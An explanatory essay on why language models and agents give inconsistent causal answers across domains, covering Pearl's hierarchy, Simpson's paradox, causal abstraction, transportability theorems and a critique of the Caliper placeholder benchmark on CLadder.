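# Inconsistent causal reasoning across domains in language models and agents, and its effect on transfer

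## What it means for causal knowledge to be inconsistent across domains

Causal questions are about what would happen to one thing if somebody changed another, such as whether a vaccine prevents an illness, whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, or which lever opens a door. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, now answer many of these questions, and agents (systems that choose and carry out actions, often built around a language model) depend on the answers whenever they plan. The domain of a causal question is the subject area, population or environment it applies to. Vaccines, labour markets and a lever puzzle in a computer game are three different domains.

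Two domains can look nothing alike and still share a causal structure, meaning the same pattern of what affects what. If a system answers a causal question correctly in one such domain but contradicts that answer in the other, it has some causal knowledge, but that knowledge is inconsistent. A system can also make the opposite mistake and carry a finding into a domain where it no longer holds. Many causal answers should change from one domain to the next, so it takes some theory to determine which ones should stay the same.

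### Seeing, doing and imagining

The usual formal tool is the structural causal model, a set of variables with an equation for each that determines its value from other variables and random background factors. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) treats each equation as a mechanism that stays the same unless someone intervenes on it. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged.

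A game with two dice shows how this differs from observing that X has the value x. Let X be the sum of the dice and Y the difference. If a player sees that X is 2, both dice must show one, so Y is 0. Falsely announcing that X is 2 doesn't change the dice, so the chance that Y is 0 is still 1 in 6.

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this framework, sorted causal questions into three levels. The lowest level is about observation, such as what a symptom reveals about a disease. The second is about action, such as whether taking an aspirin will relieve my headache. The highest is about counterfactuals, such as whether a headache that went away after I took an aspirin would have gone away without it. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost all structural causal models, data from one level are not enough to answer every question at the levels above it.

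### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has the following patients.

| Condition on arrival | Share of patients | Share who get the treatment | Recovery rate if treated | Recovery rate if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Mild | 50% | 20% | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Four in five of the treated patients are severe cases, so their overall recovery rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. Only one in five of the untreated patients is a severe case, so their rate is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.72. In a simple comparison of the two groups, treated patients do worse by 14 percentage points.

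But the treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.10 for both severe and mild patients. If the doctors treated everybody in the hospital, severity would no longer affect who gets treated, and the mix of patients would still be half severe and half mild. The recovery rate would then be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70. If they treated nobody, it would be 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60. So P(recovery | do(treat)) is 0.10 higher than P(recovery | do(not treat)), even though P(recovery | treated) is lower than P(recovery | untreated). The raw comparison is misleading because doctors give the treatment mostly to severe patients, who are less likely to recover with or without it.

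Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* gives an example from early Covid-19 data: the fatality rate among known cases was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group. The gap can also be large. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) models a clinic where doctors reserve one of two treatments for the oldest fifth of patients, none of whom would recover on either. With the model's one free parameter at 0.1, the observed recovery rate is zero for that treatment and 0.375 for the other. If everyone received the same treatment, the first would cure 40% of patients and the second 30%.

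The hospital also shows why the third level is separate. Take the untreated patients who did not recover. How many of them would have recovered with the treatment? The table does not settle it. If the treatment never sets anyone back, the answer is about 36%. If it rescues as many of these patients as the recovery rates allow, while making others worse who would have recovered without it, the answer is about 93%. Both versions reproduce every number in the table and the same average effect of 0.10. (The calculation assumes that among equally ill patients, who gets treated has nothing to do with how they would respond.)

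### Contradiction, and three things that resemble it

The hospital problem can be restated about a magazine, with the same arithmetic and the same answer. The magazine has a million subscribers, half of them at risk of leaving. It mails an advertisement to 80% of the at-risk subscribers and 20% of the loyal ones. At-risk subscribers renew at a rate of 0.5 with the advertisement and 0.4 without it, while loyal subscribers renew at 0.9 with it and 0.8 without it. The advertisement therefore raises renewals by 10 percentage points, although the people who received it renewed less often than those who did not.

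A language model that answers "helps" for the hospital and "harms" for the magazine has contradicted itself. Contradiction is convenient to test for because the tester doesn't need to know which answer is right. Consistency is only part of the goal, though, since a model that answers "harms" both times is consistent but wrong in both cases. *Better Think Thrice* (2026), a paper on training language models to handle counterfactuals, describes a true causal reasoner as one that stays coherent over any question a user could pose, including questions about interventions. By that standard, a correct answer about the hospital counts for less if it depends on the word "hospital".

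Two answers contradict each other only if the questions are on the same level. "Do treated patients recover more often?" and "Would treating people make them recover more often?" can have opposite answers in the same hospital, and a model that gives both answers is then correct. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, whether a drug "works" depends on which of the three levels the question is on. Patients who took the drug survived more often than those who did not, 74% against 32%. But survival would be 25% if everybody took it, against 40% if nobody did. Of those who went without the drug and survived, about 90% would have died had they taken it, so the doctors were choosing their patients well.

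The causal structure has to match as well, and it can differ even when the numbers are identical. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) contrasts a third variable that a drug cannot affect, such as gender, with one that it can, such as blood pressure. To apply this contrast to the hospital's figures, suppose that doctors assign the treatment by coin toss, and that "severe" now means high blood pressure after the treatment, which appears in 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones. The proportions in the data are unchanged, but the treatment now affects blood pressure, so comparing only patients with equal blood pressure would hide the harm. The raw comparison, 0.58 against 0.72, is the right one, and it shows that the treatment is harmful.

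So two questions with identical numbers can call for opposite answers, and a model that gives opposite answers may be reasoning correctly. This makes test questions hard to write. If the magazine question leaves it unclear whether subscribers were at risk before the advertisement went out or became so after reading it, a model can fill the gap with background knowledge about advertising, and its reasonable reading of a vague question will look like a contradiction. Language models also vary from one run to the next on the same wording, so disagreement between domains is evidence of inconsistency only if it exceeds that variation.

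Over-transfer is a different failure, in which a system applies a causal relation from one domain in another where it does not hold. For example, the patients in a second hospital might all take a medicine that blocks the treatment. Recovery there would be 0.4 for severe cases and 0.8 for mild ones, with or without treatment. A system that learns all this and still predicts a gain of 0.10 from treatment has over-transferred. It has not contradicted itself, since it gives the same answer for both hospitals, but the correct gain in the second is zero.

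Failed transfer is the reverse, where the relation holds in the new domain but the system doesn't use it. Suppose that in a third hospital nobody takes the blocking medicine but 90% of patients are severe. The treatment still adds 0.10, because it adds 0.10 whether or not a patient is severe. A system that has learned this from the first hospital, and has the information that the third differs only in its mix of patients, should be able to predict the effect without a new trial. If it needs as much new evidence as a system with no data from the first hospital, it has failed to transfer. An agent also fails to transfer if it solves a lever puzzle and then needs just as many attempts when only the colours of the levers have changed.

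A single answer can transfer one part of a finding correctly and another part incorrectly. In the third hospital, the recovery rate would be 0.54 with treatment and 0.44 without it. A system that reports a gain of 0.10 and a recovery rate of 0.70 is right about the effect but wrong to carry over the recovery rate. Formulas exist for working out which parts of a finding still hold in a new population, but they depend on stated assumptions about how the two populations differ. Over-transfer and failed transfer are therefore harder to score than contradiction, because the scorer has to know the truth about the second domain.

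### World models, and models that hold only locally

People commonly use the idea of a world model to think about why one system would answer the hospital question correctly and the magazine question wrongly. A world model here is whatever in a system represents the states of its environment and how actions change them, but the term has several other uses. In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, Kori and Russo (2026) complain that people apply it to mere predictors, which specify what is likely to come next, and to representations, which compress raw observations into usable variables, as well as to causal models that specify mechanisms.

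A network trained on the first hospital's records to predict recovery from treatment alone will predict 0.58 for treated patients, whereas a causal model would give 0.70. The 0.58 is an accurate forecast but a bad basis for deciding whom to treat. Kori and Russo give conditions under which a prediction about an action can be read as the effect of taking it. The main one is that the actions were random, or that the model's description of the state includes everything that influences both the action and the outcome. Here the state omits severity, and adding it would make the forecast a sound guide to action.

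*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines a world model in a way that researchers can check inside a network. The definition covers only the representation of states and leaves the effects of actions to later work. In the paper's example, a robot vacuum cleaner sees a living room through a camera. Its network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, can compute the robot's position on a floor plan from the network's internal activity. To rule out trivial cases, the same kind of function must not be able to extract the position directly from the camera image or from the network's output. For the world model to count as causal, it must also affect what the network does. A network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews met this last condition. It had a single neuron that tracked the reviewer's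 mood, and when researchers fixed that neuron's value, the generated text became positive or negative depending on the value they chose.

As Li and colleagues point out, a lookup table can predict every board position in tic-tac-toe, and it seems unhelpful to say the table has a model of the game. Similarly, a language model's correct answers about hospitals are, on their own, weak evidence that it represents severity, treatment and recovery as anything like variables.

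A local world model accounts for a system's behaviour only on some range of inputs. Li and colleagues formally define it by restricting their definition of a world model to a subset of the world's possible states. They had in mind a language model that other researchers had tuned on English descriptions of actions in a small, constrained setting. The model's internal activity tracked the state of that setting, but there was no evidence that this tracking explained anything about how the model handled unrelated text. They speculate that local models like this are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

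If that is right, inconsistency across domains is not very surprising, because the definition does not require two local models in one system to agree. A language model might have learned from medical writing that doctors treat the sickest patients first, and from marketing copy that one judges an advertisement by how its recipients behave. Each habit would work well enough on the text it came from, and nothing would force a comparison between them until someone asked the same question in both domains. This is conjecture, but there is some evidence for the weaker claim that a network can compute in different ways for different inputs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, an old and tiny language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. In its middle layers, no single informative description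 of the computation (such as "it has added the first two numbers but not yet the third") fitted all inputs, and assigning different descriptions to different inputs fitted better. The network still solved the task perfectly, so different internal procedures do not have to produce inconsistent answers.

Contradictory answers can also come from a mix of a world model and simpler rules, rather than from two world models. A network that learned the board game Othello has an internal model of the board, but Li and colleagues cite investigations showing that it also relies on brittle rules of thumb. A language model could likewise have a decent causal model of medicine but, for magazines, only an association between certain words and the answer "harms". *Caliper* (2026) found that the effect of replacing the variable names in causal questions depends sharply on the domain, which would fit either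 explanation. Behaviour can establish that two answers conflict, but finding out what produced them requires examining the model's internals.

### Causal abstraction and its two uses

The three-variable model leaves out nearly everything in the hospital, including nurses, doses and blood counts, but still gives the right answer about treating everybody. A simpler causal model is a causal abstraction of a more detailed one when, under a fixed mapping between their variables, the two agree about the effects of interventions. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) mentions the example of a gas, which physicists can describe molecule by molecule or by quantities such as temperature and pressure. Roughly, the test is whether intervening on the detailed model and then simplifying the result gives the same result as simplifying first and then making the matching intervention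 on the simple model.

A causal model is an abstraction of another only if the two agree about interventions as well as observations. A version of the hospital model without severity, fitted to the records, exactly reproduces the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients. But it predicts a recovery rate of 0.58 if everyone gets the treatment, while the fuller model predicts 0.70, so it is not an abstraction of the fuller model.

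The term has two easily confused uses in AI research. In one, the world is detailed and the AI system holds a simplified version of it. For example, a language model reads pages of clinical notes and ideally reduces them to the few variables that matter. Consistency across domains depends on this reduction. A system that reduced both the hospital and the magazine to the same three variables, with the same arrows between them, could not answer "helps" for one and "harms" for the other.

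In the other use, the AI system itself is the detailed model, and a researcher supplies the simple one. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) treats a trained network as a causal model, with neurons as the variables and the weights between layers supplying the mechanisms. A researcher then proposes a simpler causal model of what the network is doing, perhaps with one variable for severity, and checks whether changes to the network's internal activity have the effects the simpler model predicts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses this kind of match as the criterion for whether a system implements a given computation. The researcher has an advantage over the language model because, as Lorenz and Tull note, the network is perfectly known, whereas nobody has the full causal model of a labour market.

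Success in one use does not guarantee success in the other. For example, if a network always compares the raw recovery rates and ignores severity, a researcher who describes it that way has an accurate causal abstraction of the network, even though the network's model of the hospital is wrong.

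## When theory says causal knowledge should carry over

The hospital and magazine cases have the same answer because the same three-variable model correctly describes both. In real domains, someone has to establish that a simple causal model correctly describes each one. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) precisely state the condition such a model must meet in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*.

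### Intervening first or simplifying first

The condition uses two mappings. One, τ, turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the simple model. The other, ω, turns each intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the simple one. For every intervention i on an agreed list, the following must hold:

τ(P_detailed(do(i))) = P_simple(do(ω(i)))

The left side is the route that intervenes and then simplifies, and the right side is the route that simplifies first.

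Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, illustrate this with 99 voters and a campaign that can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for each voter. The simple model has only the vote totals of three groups of 33 and a variable for who won. If all members of a group respond to the advertisements in the same way, simulating the 99 voters and adding up their votes gives the same forecast as the simple model for any choice of advertisements. But if someone forces voter 3 to vote yes, it isn't clear which intervention on a group total this corresponds to, so the list of allowed interventions has to leave it out. A simple model is therefore an abstraction only relative to a list of interventions, and Rubenstein and colleagues warn that their own examples would fail with longer lists.

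Beckers and Halpern think the condition is too easy to meet. A modeller can pick background probabilities that happen to hide a difference between the models, or choose a convenient ω. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives an example where the simple model still meets the condition after losing a causal relation between two of its variables. Beckers and Halpern instead require the models to agree whatever the background probabilities are, and they derive ω from τ so that nobody can choose it separately. In their "strong" version, the simple model must also be right about every intervention expressible in its variables. People assume something close to this when they ask a chatbot a series of what-if questions.

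### Why total cholesterol has no single effect

Rubenstein and colleagues borrow an example of a failed simplification from the philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines. Researchers used to think that total cholesterol was an important cause of heart disease, and tested this by assigning patients to diets that raised or lowered it. Higher total cholesterol appeared to increase heart disease in some experiments and reduce it in others. Total cholesterol consists mainly of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective, so a diet can raise the total by raising either one.

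Suppose, for illustration, that a risk score equals 0.02 × LDL − 0.03 × HDL. Raising total cholesterol by 10 through LDL adds 0.20 to the score, while raising it by 10 through HDL subtracts 0.30. A diet that splits the increase 60:40 between LDL and HDL leaves the score unchanged. The simple model therefore can't match the detailed one, because "raise the total by 10" is one intervention in the simple model but corresponds to many in the detailed model, with different results.

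Rubenstein and colleagues also prove that causes can safely be added or averaged if they act linearly on a single outcome and each has the same effect per unit. Total cholesterol, for example, would be a good variable if LDL and HDL both had a coefficient of 0.02.

Part of the problem is that the instruction "set total cholesterol to 210" is incomplete. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) points out that total cholesterol is a sum by definition, so raising it while every component still obeys its own equation produces a contradiction. The modeller has to specify which component will stop obeying its equation. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) considers a model with only two variables, total cholesterol and heart disease. They are correlated, so the model needs an arrow between them, but neither direction gives a valid model under the interventions the paper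 considers.

A language model that has read about both kinds of diet might therefore answer that raising total cholesterol is harmful in one context and protective in another, and both answers could accurately report sound experiments. The fault is in the question, which doesn't specify how much of the increase is LDL. The total can still be a useful variable within one region. Where every change in diet puts 80% of the increase into LDL, raising the total by 10 reliably adds 0.10 to the score. Where the share is 40%, the same increase reliably subtracts 0.10. Anyone who applies the first finding to the second region has over-transferred it, and the term "total cholesterol" doesn't indicate that the regions differ.

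### One environment, all environments, or a limited set

In this literature, an environment is a probability distribution over the background factors that a model doesn't explain. Rubenstein and colleagues' condition has to hold in only one environment, while Beckers and Halpern's stricter version has to hold in all of them. Their version requires that for every distribution of background factors in the detailed model, some matching distribution makes the simple model right without changing its equations.

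Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, argue that nobody can learn an abstraction of the stricter kind from data, because that would require data from infinitely many environments. Their method instead considers every environment within a chosen statistical distance of the one the data come from. For each environment, it measures the gap between the results of the two routes, averaged over interventions. It then picks the τ whose largest gap across these environments is smallest. With a distance of zero, the method reduces to the earlier ones, which fit τ to a single environment, and a larger distance gives a stronger guarantee. They report that their method beat the earlier ones when the environment shifted. It assumes linear simplifications, additive noise and no hidden common causes, and the last of these is a strong assumption in medicine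 or economics.

Exact agreement is rare. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, discuss a climate model that reduces maps of wind speed and sea temperature over the Pacific to two variables, one of whose states corresponds to El Niño. The reduced model's predictions are useful but approximate, as are those of the ideal gas law. If both domains in a matched test rest on approximations, we should expect small differences between the answers, and a reversal of sign is much stronger evidence of a contradiction than a gap of a few points.

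### Moving an effect to a new population

A finding can also change for a perfectly good reason. In the third hospital, the treatment effect survived a new mix of patients because it was 0.10 for severe and mild cases alike. When groups respond differently, the average has to move with the mix. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give a formula for this. They imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results we want to apply in New York, where people are older:

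P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

Here z is an age group and the star marks New York. The formula weights the trial result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population. This requires only the age distribution from New York, so no second trial is necessary.

Suppose a treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.3 in young people and lowers it by 0.1 in old people. In a city where 70% of people are young, the average effect is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.1 = +0.18. In a city where 20% are young, it is 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.02. The average effect is negative whenever young people make up less than a quarter of the population. A system that answers "helps" for the first city and "harms" for the second is consistent, because both answers follow from one causal model. A system that answers "helps" for both has over-transferred the first city's result to the second.

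The formula relies on the assumption that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. Pearl and Bareinboim show how easily such an assumption fails by replacing age with language proficiency, which is correlated with age but has no effect on the outcome. Suppose that in the first city all the young have low proficiency and all the old have high proficiency, so 70% of people score low. In a second city only 20% score low. Reweighting by proficiency gives an effect of −0.02 in the second city, which is correct if fewer people score low there because the population is older. But if the second city has the same ages as the first and its schools teach languages earlier, the effect there is still +0.18, and the reweighted estimate has the wrong sign.

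If nobody has recorded age, the data can't distinguish these two stories. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that whether a finding carries over is a causal question, not a statistical one. They draw their assumptions in a selection diagram, which is a causal graph with an extra arrow into each variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations. Leaving an arrow out means assuming that the mechanism is the same. An effect is transportable if one can compute it for the second population from experiments and observations in the first plus observations alone in the second. If every variable gets an extra arrow, data from the first population don't help.

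The right formula also depends on what differs between the populations. Suppose z is a biological marker that the treatment changes, and the populations differ only in how strongly the treatment changes it. Under Pearl and Bareinboim's assumptions for this case, each level of the marker should be weighted by how common it is among people in the new population who take the treatment, P*(z | x), rather than by its share of that population as a whole. So a language model that has learned to "adjust for whatever differs" will handle age correctly but not proficiency or markers.

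### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Pearl and Bareinboim's theory is for people who reason from explicit causal assumptions. A neural network might not need any, since it can exploit regularities that nobody would think to include in a causal graph. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that this approach has limits.

Their agent observes part of its environment, makes one decision, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Then the environment shifts. The basic shifts are local interventions, which change a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as setting it to a constant or adding 5 to it. A mixture applies different local interventions with given probabilities. The agent is told what the shift was, but it can't retrain. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared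 with the best possible policy.

Suppose the agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of this kind, its policies are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the utility. If its regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, with an error that grows in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

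The proof relies on finding the points where the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent decides whether to recommend the treatment to the whole of the first city, where 70% of people are young, and its utility is the average effect. It should recommend the treatment as long as more than 25% of people are young. We then tell the agent that a randomly chosen fraction q of the population has become old. The share of young people falls to 0.7 × (1 − q), which drops below 25% when q passes 9/14, or about 0.64. An observer who knows the utilities and sees the recommendation change at that point can calculate the city's original share of young people as 0.25 / (1 − 9/14) = 0.7, without asking the agent about it. Richens and Everitt's algorithm runs many such queries on different variables to recover the graph as well.

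One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them to relearn the job. The doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms to keep making good decisions there and after any other such change. The same would be true of a medical AI system.

The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on the environment and that the decision does not affect the variables that determine the utility. The second assumption excludes most agents that act over many steps, though Richens and Everitt expect their results to extend to these agents.

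### Why good scores in separate domains are not enough

This argument's premises require much more than good performance in medicine, economics and marketing, so the argument does not show that a language model that does well in all three has a causal model of the world.

An agent that memorises "recommend" for the city with 70% young people and "don't recommend" for the one with 20% is optimal in both. It can do this with a two-row lookup table, without knowing that age matters. Its two decisions are consistent with any break-even point between 20% and 70%, so we can't infer from them what it would do in a city with 40% young people, where the effect is +0.06 and it should recommend the treatment. Richens and Everitt still expect an agent that copes with a smaller set of shifts to have some causal knowledge, but not all of it.

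The theorem's shifts also act on one fixed set of variables. Moving from the hospital to the magazine replaces patients with subscribers, and Richens and Everitt list a change in the set of variables among the shifts that are not naturally interventions. So if an agent meets the theorem's premises only in medicine, the theorem implies nothing about marketing. If the agent met them in both domains, its policies would encode an accurate causal model of each, and its decisions would agree wherever the causal structures did.

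Good scores on fresh data from the same sources don't help much either. Suppose the training records contain a symptom and a disease that usually occur together. Without further assumptions, the records are consistent with the disease causing the symptom or the symptom causing the disease, and a predictor can be equally accurate in both cases. Now suppose a new ward gives everyone a pill that suppresses the symptom. The disease will become rarer only if the symptom causes it. A system that handles the new ward correctly must have identified the direction of causation, so Richens and Everitt describe this kind of transfer as containing a hidden problem of causal discovery.

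Finally, the premises concern worst-case performance. An agent that is perfect under 95 of 100 shifts and useless under the other 5 has the same average score as one that falls 5% short under all 100, but the theorem gives a useful guarantee only for the second. I put less weight on this gap than on the others, because some evidence suggests that averages can be enough within a single environment.

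### Many goals in one environment

That evidence comes from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, who keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see all of them, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between sequences. The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as an optimal agent would. They prove that the agent's policy then determines the probability p of every transition from one state to the next under each action, with an error of at most

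√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method is to let the agent choose between two goals. Suppose a lever opens a door with an unknown probability. The agent achieves one goal if the door opens at most k times in n pulls, and the other if it opens more than k times. By varying k and noting where the agent's choice switches, we can estimate the probability without watching the lever.

For a transition with p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is about 0.11 when n is 51 and 0.03 when n is 501. For rare events, the permitted error is much larger relative to the probability. With p = 0.01 and n = 51, it is about 0.02, so the agent could treat a 1% risk as 3% or as zero. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no world model. Richens and colleagues prove that its policy can be optimal and still contain no information about the transition probabilities.

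They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error when average regret on long goals was low. The environment was small and artificial, but the result suggests that the theorem's worst-case premise is stricter than necessary. It doesn't show that causal knowledge carries over between domains, since all the goals were in one environment.

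Richens and colleagues argue that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with new domains than with new goals. Imagine that an agent's world contains the air pressure and the reading on a barometer, which always change together. The agent can reach any goal if it knows how the pair will change after each action, even if it doesn't know that the pressure determines the reading. It needs to know that only when somebody jams the needle, which is a change of domain. Kori and Russo observe that research on these theorems still mostly treats a world model as a set of transition probabilities. Such a model can be perfect and still lack the causal direction that matters when the domain changes.

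### Testing learned world models against the same condition

Some agents have an explicit world model, a component that compresses observations into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, test these models with a condition very similar to the one for abstractions. Encoding the environment after it changes should give the same internal state as encoding it before the change and then predicting. They also require the encoding to lose no information about the environment's state, which causal abstraction doesn't require.

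They trained three such systems, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on three simple control tasks (a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and a reaching arm). None was faithful in this sense. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which learn from reward, could score well on a task while their world models predicted badly even a few steps ahead. For the pole on a cart, predictions from camera images drifted from the true motion within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. Much of the problem was with velocity. Decoders trained on the internal states recovered positions with 0–7% of the error of a shuffled control, and velocities with 3–22%.

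This doesn't refute Richens and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem assumes competence at many goals, and DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned one task at a time. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also suggest that the missing knowledge may be in the parts of the agent that choose actions, which would compensate for a poor world model. They tested predictions on sequences of random actions, which reach states that a competent agent may rarely see, so some of these models might be more accurate in the states the agent usually visits. Even so, an agent can earn a high reward in an environment whose behaviour its world model predicts incorrectly.

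## Tests that keep the causal structure and change the subject matter

The simplest way to test a language model for consistency is to change a question's words but keep its structure and numbers, as in the hospital and magazine examples. Much of the evidence comes from CLadder, a family of questions that researchers built during a dispute in 2023.

### The "causal parrots" dispute

Emre Kıcıman and others reported encouraging results for language models on causal tasks, which some researchers took as evidence that larger models had learned to reason about causes. Matej Zečević and others suggested instead that the models were "causal parrots", repeating what people have written about causes and effects. In support of this view, Chang (2026) argues in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that training a model to predict the next word rewards it for learning P(Y | X) but gives it no signal that distinguishes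 this from P(Y | do(X)). The argument is weaker than it sounds, because people also write about experiments, and Chang's formal claim covers only causal structures that the training text does not explicitly represent.

A model that says smoking causes cancer could be reasoning or remembering, and everyday questions can't show which. So Zhijing Jin and others wrote CLadder, a program that picks a causal graph, a set of probabilities and one of ten types of question. It computes the right answer and turns the problem into a short story that ends in a yes-or-no question. The questions cover all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. Because the program computes each answer from the graph and the numbers, it can pose the same kind of problem about smoking, made-up words, or causal links that defy common sense.

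*Caliper* reports that GPT-4 got 62% of the questions right in the original tests and LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, got 44%. Random guessing would get about 50%. Jin and others concluded that language models might still be far from reliable. They also replaced the nouns with nonsense words. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made almost no difference to performance.

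Another way to separate reasoning from memory is to ask about events that happened after a model's training ended. In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote questions from news published in 2024 and gave them to four older models. All four did much worse than on earlier causal questions, and even Claude 3 Opus stayed below 70% on the harder version of the new questions. Chi and colleagues attributed the drop to the unfamiliar text. But the new questions differed in structure from the old ones, and the harder version included misleading false causes, so the questions may have been more difficult.

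### Swapping names for placeholders

*Caliper* makes a closer comparison by replacing the variable names in CLadder questions, so that "smoking" becomes X1 and "cancer" becomes X2, while keeping the numbers and the causal graph the same. A model that works from the structure should do equally well on both versions. The gap between them is the model's accuracy on the original questions minus its accuracy on the renamed ones.

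One of the questions shows how variable names can help. It asks whether having a sister increases the chance of low cholesterol. Among patients not assigned a drug treatment, 71% have low cholesterol and 48% have a sister. Among those assigned the treatment, 76% have low cholesterol and 8% have a sister. The story is absurd, but the question can be answered with a standard calculation. Assignment raises the rate of low cholesterol by 5 percentage points and lowers the share with a sister by 40 points. If assignment affects cholesterol only through having a sister, and having a sister has the same effect on everybody, that effect is 0.05 / −0.40 = −0.125, so the answer is no.

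Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, correctly answered "no" to this question with 99% confidence. After placeholders replaced "treatment", "cholesterol" and "having", it answered "yes" with 55% confidence. It probably based its first answer mostly on the common belief that sisters don't affect cholesterol.

The paper's abstract gives the number of models as nine, but its experiments include fourteen, five small and nine large. The headline gap of 7.6 percentage points is the average for the small models only, whose accuracy on questions about interventions fell from 61.8% to 54.2%. The large models had an average gap of 6.7 points, with individual gaps from −0.8 to 10.2. The small models' gap was −0.4 points on observational questions and 2.7 on counterfactual ones.

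The gap also varied a lot between stories. It was 21.3 points for vaccines and 12.1 for smoking, but −8.8 for a story about water, where the small models did better with placeholders. *Caliper* concludes that models do well on familiar subjects because they remember the causal relations involved. I wouldn't put much weight on the ranking of stories. With 500 questions about interventions and 37 everyday stories in CLadder, a story had about 14 questions on average, so one changed answer moved a model's score on it by about 7 points. For vaccines, the standard deviation between models was 15.4 points.

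The paper also seems to have based its domain labels on the results. It calls the five stories with the largest gaps "high-prior domains" and the five with the smallest "neutral domains", without separately measuring how strong people's prior beliefs about each subject are. A story about penguins is in the high-prior group, with a gap of 18.5, and one about tax is in the neutral group.

### Other explanations for the gap

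The small models got 50.8% of the original observational questions right, and a harder question won't lower the score of a model that is already guessing. The lack of a gap there therefore doesn't prove, as *Caliper* claims, that placeholders don't just make every question harder. The same problem affects the nonsense questions, where the gap also vanished. Two of the five small models gave the same answer to nearly all of those, and the other three scored near chance. Questions that ask whether doing one thing raises the chance of another had the largest average gap of any type, 10.7 points, and also the highest starting accuracy, 72%.

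Some of the replacements also made the question inconsistent with the data. In one example, the data give the chance of a ringing alarm for people who drink coffee (66%) and people who don't (42%), and the original question is whether drinking coffee increases that chance. The new version still refers to people who drink coffee in the data, but to "X2 coffee" in the question. In another example, as printed, "freckles" becomes X3 in the data and X2 in the question, although X2 already stands for the treatment, so the right answer is no longer clear.

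The paper acknowledges some awkward grammar but argues that it can't be the main cause, partly because the gap disappears on nonsense questions. That argument fails because scores on those questions were already too low to drop further. Words like "drinking" may also appear most often in questions of the form "Will drinking coffee increase...", the type with the largest gap. Nobody has reported how much of the gap would remain if every replacement were grammatical.

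*Caliper* found much larger gaps on two other question sets, with the large models losing about 30 points on CRASS and 18 on e-CARE. These questions test common sense and come with no causal graph, so the method replaces every noun with a placeholder. One question might ask what would have happened if a glass had landed on a pillow instead of a stone floor. With the nouns replaced, an X1 lands on an X2 instead of an X3, and nobody could tell whether it breaks. The loss of accuracy therefore measures how much information the nouns carried.

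The scoring method matters too. On CLadder, *Caliper* compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the answer, so the models could not write out a calculation. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, had a gap of 3.2 points, about half the average for the large models, though about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer. Qwen2.5-14B could do a good part of the task without the names after seeing five solved examples. It then got 72.2% of the placeholder questions right, compared with 64.0% of the original questions without examples.

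One large model, Hermes-3-405B, scored 0.8 points higher with placeholders, which *Caliper* attributes to the unusual way its developers tuned it. That is a difference of four answers out of 500, so it may not need an explanation. The other 13 models all did worse with placeholders, which makes the effect hard to dismiss, but the experiment does not establish how much of it comes from remembered causal relations and how much from damaged questions.

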